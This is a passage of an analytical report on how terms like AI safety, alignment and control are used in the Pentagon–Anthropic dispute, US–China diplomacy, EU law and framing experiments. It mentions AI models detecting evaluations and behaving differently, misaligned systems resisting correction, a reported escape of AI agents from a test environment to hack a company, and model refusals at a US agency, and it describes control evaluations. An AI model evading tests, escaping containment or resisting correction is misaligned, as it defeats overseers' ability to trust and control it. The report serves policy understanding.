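Hegseth's argument about speed is partly reasonable. An army that waits a year for a better system may lose soldiers whom an imperfect one would have saved. Safety engineers also accept risks, but only after studying a particular hazard, whereas Hegseth weighed the risks of delay against those of imperfection for AI in general and in advance. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo does not name safety standards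 among the requirements to be waived, but the board's power could cover military safety standards, since they are not statutes.

The memo also changes the meaning of "responsible AI", the term that Andrew Ng recommends in place of "AI safety". In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes being able to be switched off if the system behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth's section on "responsible AI", which neither repeals nor mentions these principles, replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", by which he meant models free from social ideology and from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Officials were to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A speaker who recommends responsible AI at the Pentagon may therefore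 seem to endorse removing safeguards that they want to keep.

### Safeguard or policy preference?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's refusal to accept a new clause in its Pentagon contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked the company in autumn 2025 to permit all lawful uses, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

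Anthropic defended its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance on different grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the armed forces. A safety engineer might say something similar about operating a machine outside its design conditions. His argument about surveillance was political. He said AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and later added that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. The limit on autonomous warfare should lapse once the technology improves, but Anthropic might want to keep the one on surveillance permanently.

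Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, treated the whole matter as political. He directed much of his criticism at Claude's "constitution", a document of values and principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called it an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him as saying that the model's constitution is "not the US Constitution". According to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, he told CNBC that a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" could pollute the supply chain and leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour.

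AI researchers would call training on such a document an alignment technique, and Lin described Anthropic's alignment training as making Claude follow "human values and intentions" more reliably. Michael asked whose values those were, a fair question that AI researchers also ask. He argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not add rules of its own. He also feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation, when nobody has time to argue with it. In a milder case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

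But Michael conflated the model's training with the company's contract. The two disputed limits were terms of use. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the military version or see how the department was using it. Signing the new clause would not have changed the model's behaviour or any preferences its training had given it. A buyer worried about refusals needs to test the model, which the department and its contractors already did before putting each version into use.

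The two sides also understood one offer in opposite ways. Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic saw an exception as making its terms more flexible, while an officer would notice that he had to call a company before acting. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Amodei replied in a public statement two days later that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

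The sense of "control" that concerns suppliers, rather than people losing control of a machine, comes from this dispute. Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the armed forces. President Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control" company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute and objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

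Michael's memo also contains a more technical misunderstanding. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, or that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data. But a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. To change its behaviour, the company has to train and deliver a new model. Michael's fear is sensible for ordinary software, which a supplier can update remotely. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had access to models in use.

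These statements are useful evidence of how senior officials talk about alignment, but both sides were trying to win a public argument. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to national security, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, so he may not have believed everything he said about the company's hostility. Hegseth and Michael are also civilian appointees, and the officers under them may not share their views. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

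The government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the first was unlawful. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the second law also covers a supplier who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not require malice. The dissenting judge would have required it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court thought it reasonable to fear that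 Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, alignment training that AI researchers regard as a safeguard can count as a product risk in American procurement law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain military operations. The majority also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy of AI safety played no part. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the first designation from largely the same facts. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument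 that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

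### Alignment as hitting the right target

CNAS published *Off Target* on 24 March, three weeks after the designations. It defines AI alignment for defence readers as "ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives", and acknowledges in a note that others also use the term for AI's wider effects on society. This definition avoids the dispute over values as far as possible. It also resembles the military concept of commander's intent, though CNAS does not make the comparison. Officers already distinguish between a subordinate who fails at a task and one who competently does something else.

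A CNAS paper makes the same distinction between an unreliable system and a misaligned one. Improving a system helps if it is merely not good enough, but can make matters worse if it has learned the wrong objective. The paper's example is a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things.

Suppose engineers train two systems to find missile launchers in aerial photographs, and every launcher in the training pictures stands beside a fuel truck. System A learns to recognise launchers, while System B learns to recognise fuel trucks. In a test with 100 launchers, each parked next to a truck, both systems mark 70 of the right places. The engineers improve both, and in the next test both score 95. In a war, the enemy parks its 100 launchers far from its 100 trucks. System A finds 95 launchers, but System B marks 95 trucks and no launchers. Before the improvement, System B would have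 marked 70 trucks, so the improved version sends missiles at 25 more wrong targets.

The paper's second point about misalignment is that the tests could not distinguish between the two systems. CNAS illustrates this with a real experiment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a computer game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

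A test engineer might reply that System B is simply unreliable, and that someone should have photographed launchers without trucks. That would be a good argument about a system that only labels pictures, where calling it "misaligned" adds little. The term is more useful for systems that plan and act over long periods. CNAS writes that an inefficient logistics program wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one may keep pushing in the wrong direction and create a serious weakness. It may also work against attempts to correct it.

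Unlike a Patriot battery, some recent AI models can apparently detect when they are being tested, which undermines the assumption that a system will behave in service as it did in trials. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

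CNAS also gives Michael's complaint some technical support. Developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work may require a system to withhold information from someone without clearance, deceive an enemy or help with the use of force. A model that is well aligned by consumer product standards could therefore be badly aligned with a soldier's legitimate purposes. The remedy CNAS suggests is harder than removing the training, because the model has to learn to keep secrets and deceive when authorised without carrying these habits into other work.

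For cases where alignment fails, the paper recommends "control evaluations". Testers assume the model is working against its operators, give it the access it would have in actual use, such as email or a code repository, and check whether the safeguards would catch it. This is the narrow meaning of "AI control", and a defence audience may accept it easily because it resembles the usual precautions against spies on the staff.

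Throughout, CNAS presents alignment as necessary for the armed forces to use AI more widely. It argues that the main obstacle used to be models' limited abilities and will increasingly be whether anyone can trust them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds much AI safety research, paid for the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, commented on it before publication, but the acknowledgements do not include his view of the word "alignment".

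## Do the words keep their meaning across languages and in diplomacy?

English has separate words for safety and security, so English speakers can argue about which of the two an AI institute should work on. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan*, and so does German, *Sicherheit*. A literal German translation would not show that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, because both names become *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. German engineers who need the distinction add another word, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* (protection against malfunctions) and *Informationssicherheit* (protection of data), or borrow the English terms.

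French has two words for safety and security, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but industries use them differently. At a French airport, *sécurité* means preventing accidents and *sûreté* means preventing attacks. At a nuclear power station, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, while *sécurité* is broader and includes protection against sabotage. Shortly before the Paris summit of 2025, France founded a national institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI. A translator could reasonably call it a safety institute or a security institute.

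"Control" is also awkward in French, because *contrôle* often means a check, such as a ticket inspection. The French version of the EU's AI Act uses *contrôle humain* for what the English version calls "human oversight" and the German version calls *Aufsicht* (supervision). A French lawyer and a British campaigner might therefore agree that AI needs human control while the lawyer is thinking of a manager reviewing a recruitment tool's decisions and the campaigner is thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off.

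### One sentence, several translations

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

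Official translators translated the middle part differently. The English report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has "safety risks", as does the Reuters version in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). But the Chinese embassy in Washington wrote "security risks" in a statement that Reuters quotes in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Xinhua's Korean report, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), has *boan*, which usually means security against intruders and leaks, although Korean also has *anjeon*, a close relative of *anquan* that usually means safety. Xinhua's Russian report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), uses neither word and mentions only "risks associated with" AI.

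The two English versions seem to describe different offers. Guarding against "safety risks" suggests work on faults, so the two governments might compare how they test models or warn each other when a system behaves unexpectedly. Guarding against "security risks" suggests work on hackers, terrorists and stolen technology, which is a harder subject for the two governments because each suspects the other of hacking and theft. The Chinese sentence allows both readings, and it also leaves open whether the risks come from AI systems or threaten them.

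The translators may have picked the word that came to mind. Still, an American official who read only the embassy's statement would have no reason to suspect that "safety" was an equally good translation of *anquan*. All these versions keep the phrase about human control at the end of the sentence, so Xi's statement covers the danger of losing control of AI whichever word the translator chose.

### "Controllable" and "alignment" in Chinese

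Chinese officials have long asked for AI that is *kekong*, or controllable. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for development that is *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable. *Kekong* can refer to at least three things.

The first meaning concerns supply. In the common phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", the word "controllable" describes technology that foreign companies and governments cannot cut off or tamper with. A ministry that asks for controllable chips in this sense probably wants chips made in China rather than chips that can be switched off. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic came from a similar fear of depending on a supplier.

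"Controllable" can also refer to control over information. China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" in their systems' output. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass an *anquan* assessment and register their algorithms. If a chatbot answered accurately about a forbidden subject, that would be a failure of control in this sense, though an American safety engineer would see nothing wrong with it.

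The third meaning is the one that concerns AI safety researchers. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework, with "AI Safety Governance" in its English title, warning that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. Chinese policy therefore does include the fear of losing control of AI. But a speaker who quotes a Chinese call for "controllable AI" as evidence of this fear needs to check which meaning is intended.

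Chinese researchers usually translate "alignment" as *duiqi*, which means lining things up, as with the margins of a page. Managers in Chinese technology companies also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, which is close to the third possible reading of Hegseth's "imperfect alignment". Forming an alliance between countries has a separate word, *jiemeng*, so Chinese diplomats are less likely than English-speaking ones to think of blocs when they hear about AI alignment. The association exists in French, where *alignement* also applies to countries, as in the *Mouvement des non-alignés* (Non-Aligned Movement). Neither translation specifies whose values the system should follow.

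### Shared words and different aims

Governments could use words that translate exactly and still mean different things by them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for such differences. The texts were published between 2023 and 2025 and include the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

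They treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms, then moved a window of 15 terms along each text and counted which terms appeared in the same window. To find the terms most closely associated with "safety" or *anquan*, they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a,b)

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever appear together. In the European texts, "safety" was in about 22% of windows and "health" in 13%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about 2.9% of windows, but they did so in 9.6%, which gives a score of 0.52.

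| Texts | Term | Closest associations |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety | Health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | Safety | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23) |
| China | *Anquan* | Stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang also measured which terms were most strongly connected to other well-connected terms. In Europe these were steps in product approval, such as conformity assessments. In the United States they were fields where people use AI, such as education, employment and finance. In China they were terms about generated content and how to label it. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. Europe certifies a product, the United States improves a system's performance, and China keeps a service from disturbing social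 order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that governments that agree on "AI safety" may have agreed on very little.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, especially for the United States. A word that appears once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" were each in exactly 15 windows. The finding that American officials treat safety as an engineering property therefore seems to depend on a single mention of each word. "Health" was in 975 windows of the European texts, or about 65 mentions, so that association is much firmer. "Stability" had about nine mentions in the Chinese texts, and "evaluation or testing" scored almost as high. These results don't justify the claim that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with social order.

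The comparison also sets the English word "safety" against a Chinese word that means both safety and security, so some of the difference might have disappeared if the researchers had combined the two English words. The types of text also differ, and a law about approving products will mention approval procedures in any country. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the American results are weak evidence of the vocabulary Vance or Lutnick uses.

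Guo and Zhang make a stronger practical point when they warn that a shared word doesn't show that two governments will test for the same things. But they go too far when they call the obstacles to coordination "structurally prohibitive", because officials can cooperate on a narrow task without a common theory of safety. For example, two governments that disagree about what AI is for can still agree to call each other when an AI system attacks a power grid.

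### From a Safety Summit to an Impact Summit

The international AI summits have had a different name each time, and "safety" was only in the first.

| Date | Place | Name | What the hosts wanted to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most advanced models, and how to act on them together |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity as equal aims |
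| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Practical benefits for "people, planet and progress", especially in poorer countries |

The network of government institutes that test AI models also changed its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By then the British and American members had dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name describes the work the members still had in common.

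Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, sees the changes as a retreat. His main example is the G7's 2025 statement on AI for prosperity, which does not contain the word "safety". The statement also leaves out deepfake fraud and biological threats, and the missing word would prove little without those omissions. Two years earlier, the G7's code of conduct had recommended testing for biological dangers and for models that can copy themselves. Kraus adds that NATO's 2025 plan for adopting new technology accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" for the sake of speed.

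Kraus attributes the shift only partly to Trump. France was planning its Action Summit before Trump's election, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI. Kraus connects this with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the AI Act could kill it. If Kraus is right, the French government had a commercial reason to talk about action instead of safety well before Vance's speech.

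The other reading is that the hosts changed the name to give more countries a reason to come. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The Paris summit, which India co-chaired, drew participants from more than 100 countries, and New Delhi was the first summit held in the Global South. Most of the participating countries have no company that builds the most advanced models. Their ministers may care more about whether their farmers and hospitals will get useful AI than about whether a laboratory in California will lose control of its models, and "impact" covers both concerns.

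Both readings can be true, since a host who adds subjects to attract more countries leaves less time for catastrophic risks. The agreements that governments and companies made are better evidence than the titles. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. Paris produced large investments but no comparable promise, which supports Kraus's reading. But the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park is still called the International AI Safety Report, and several institutes continue to test models together. Kraus mentions both but calls such work increasingly the exception.

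His example of the 2025 Munich Security Conference is also less clear than he suggests. He describes it as part of the shift from risks to opportunities, but Peter Kyle called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic there. A count of how often officials say "safety" would miss that speech.

### How European law fixes a meaning

Lawmakers can make a term less dependent on translation by attaching duties to it. The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, all equally authoritative, so no government can insist that the English wording overrides the others.

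The AI Act's phrase "alignment with human intent" comes from a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. This one lists unintended "issues of control" relating to such alignment among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, along with cyber-attacks and self-copying models. This mention of control fits what Jha and colleagues call Takeover Avoidance better than Task Reliability.

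The duties are in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack, and test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article doesn't use the word "alignment", so a company cannot comply just by declaring its model aligned.

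The July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they obey the law, is more specific. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment as one possible cause. A signatory must work out how loss of control could happen with its own model, test for it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. It then reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

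"Direct, modify or shut down" is much easier to translate than "control", because each verb describes something people can try and fail to do. But the definition has limits, because the company proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge that level. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign it, as Meta did, and try to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act in another way.

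### A dialogue with two names

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed on what to call it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to talks between their governments during Trump's visit to China in May.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, and that he hoped other countries would do the same. According to Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*, he thought the old term undervalued the technology and the new one sounded much better. In the same speech he repeated his opposition to regulating AI.

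Xi visited the White House two days later. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* compares the two governments' accounts of the results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it a China–US artificial intelligence dialogue. Otherwise the accounts largely match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting planned for the autumn, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

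The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not quite confirm this. Its spokesperson said that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", as translated in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The word translated as "phrase" is *tifa* in the original Chinese, which 赵 (2026) reported for state television in *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应*. Chinese officials use *tifa* to mean a deliberately chosen political formula, and China can respect the US formula without adopting it.

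China kept to this position in November. In the official account of the Shenzhen meeting by 杨 and 王, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence, a few lines apart. Trump told reporters the next day that Xi liked his term. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he added, "Problem is, it may be too super", and announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He had chosen the name as praise but now used it to explain why the technology needed limits. He gave no details of the guardrails, and when NBC asked what he meant by having them on a minimum basis, he answered that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

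Having two names for the dialogue need not cause trouble, because both governments know what the talks are about. Less visible differences in wording may matter more. In September Xi had asked both sides to "maintain human control over AI technologies", in the wording of Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, talked about "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). American officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control" in the debate on autonomous weapons, though Bessent may not have had that debate in mind.

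After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". It is unclear what counts as "involved" or "major". A captain who switches her ship's guns to automatic is involved in what they do next, and one government may consider a drone strike minor while the other considers it an act of war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, so there are no official English and Chinese versions to compare.

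The new American term also has an older meaning. Since at least Bostrom's book, researchers have used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which may not exist yet, whereas Trump uses it for the AI that people already have. Both meanings appear in the article by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. In it, Trump opposes anything that would "stifle" superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". She was responding to an essay about machines a thousand times smarter than people, but an official who has learned the new meaning could think she wants to ban existing chatbots.

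## What do experiments show about framing AI risk?

An experiment could have tested Peter Kyle's claim that the name "AI Security Institute" matched what most people would expect. Researchers have run several experiments on messages about AI risk, but most vary the whole argument rather than a single word, and most study the public rather than officials.

### What gets a legislator's attention

The experiment closest to policymakers took place in late 2021, when Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports what the offices did with the emails.

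All the emails invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators. There were six versions, which the researchers sent out at random. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral facts about AI with links to fact sheets. A control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in emphasis, with some stressing economic and international competition and others stressing ethical and social effects.

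The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher among those that received a story. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, the figures for the other two groups would have been 128 and 134. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories engage legislators just as well as expert information, even on a technical subject.

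Offices responded equally to the ethical and the competitive emphasis, and Schiff and Schiff write in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that this was true of both parties. This does not necessarily contradict the debates in Idaho and Colorado, where bills lost Republican votes because of talk of racial bias. A Republican aide can click on a story about a wrongful arrest without agreeing to anything, and may want to know what the other side is saying.

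The summary calls the stories "persuasive", which the data don't show. The researchers recorded whether an office engaged with the email, not whether anyone changed their mind, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant. The control email also offered less to read about AI, so part of the increase may come from having something relevant to click on. The comparison between stories and facts doesn't have this problem.

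Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out the dilemma that the legislatures with the least access to information were also the hardest to reach. The study predates ChatGPT and compared competition and ethics framings, so it doesn't show how legislators respond to warnings of catastrophe.

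Research on another subject, drug addiction, suggests that it also matters whose story is told. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two trials, legislators were more likely to open a fact sheet when the sender described their own experience of drug use or their reasons for studying it. The US National Science Foundation and a Penn State research consortium funded the trials.

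### What worries people, and what might move them

Critics of the focus on extinction fear that it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were consistently much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

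This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that one worry pushes another out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee with one day for hearings has to choose its witnesses, and a newspaper has to choose which stories go on its front page.

People who are worried about extinction may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages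 and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if participants often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

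People who rate subjects one at a time often call all of them important. Forced choices avoid this problem, but their scores are only relative. If everyone were very likely to sign a petition about jobs and fairly likely to sign one about extinction, the extinction message would lose every comparison with the jobs message but still collect plenty of signatures. The test had no comparison group that read no message, so it can't show whether the extinction message had any effect. Participants also only said what would move them, and nobody had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

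Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score with findings from psychology that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test can't show which of these lowered the score. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality or mental health, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants, which counts against the first explanation. People may find a weapon easier to imagine than a takeover by machines.

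Lack of concern does not explain the result either. The paper cites polls in which about 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI. In the group's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions were not identical, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that about as many people worry about loss of control as about jobs.

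The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public engagement with AI risk and tries to increase it. They write that they were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. But the result supports the kind of campaign they recommend, which starts with jobs and children.

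### Making catastrophe plausible

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, used dial tests to look for the best order in which to present several themes. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

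The script that worked best begins with problems people already have, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and hacked a company that hosts AI models. It turns to catastrophe only after that, first through people who misuse AI and then through AI acting on its own. It ends with specific remedies, including government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch".

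The July version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build advanced AI. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of, and reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". People who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now found it believable.

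An actual event may well persuade people who distrust the heads of technology companies, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and it admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. No group heard the new script without the incident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from including it. The summary gives no scores, number of participants or sponsor.

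In July, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for these measures may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill them. That argument might still affect how much priority people give the subject, or whether they support measures that would burden them more, but Engagious did not test this.

The conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. The Republican legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed were similarly wary of formal regulation. The liberals instead doubted whether companies would obey the rules and whether the government was competent to enforce them. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health and the economy, though a company that opposed regulation would probably write a more convincing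 script.

### Calming the same fear

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives advocates nearly the opposite advice. The institute, a nonprofit in Washington, wants people to see how AI can reproduce society's biases and considers fear of an AI takeover a distraction. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI is not aware or conscious as people are. In focus groups and interviews, the addition seemed to reassure people who had expected AI to take over, and they began to talk about how humans use AI.

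The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement describes the tests behind this advice. In a pilot survey, 250 people each received one of five definitions, and 21% said afterwards that their understanding of AI had changed. Three larger experiments, between July 2022 and March 2023, involved 7,867 American adults. Most read one of 32 short messages for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a series of statements.

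Most of the effects were small. A message that compared AI to an amplifier of society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% relative to the control group and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 3.6%. Messages about the people who build and run AI systems reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. The largest change in the published charts was about 7%.

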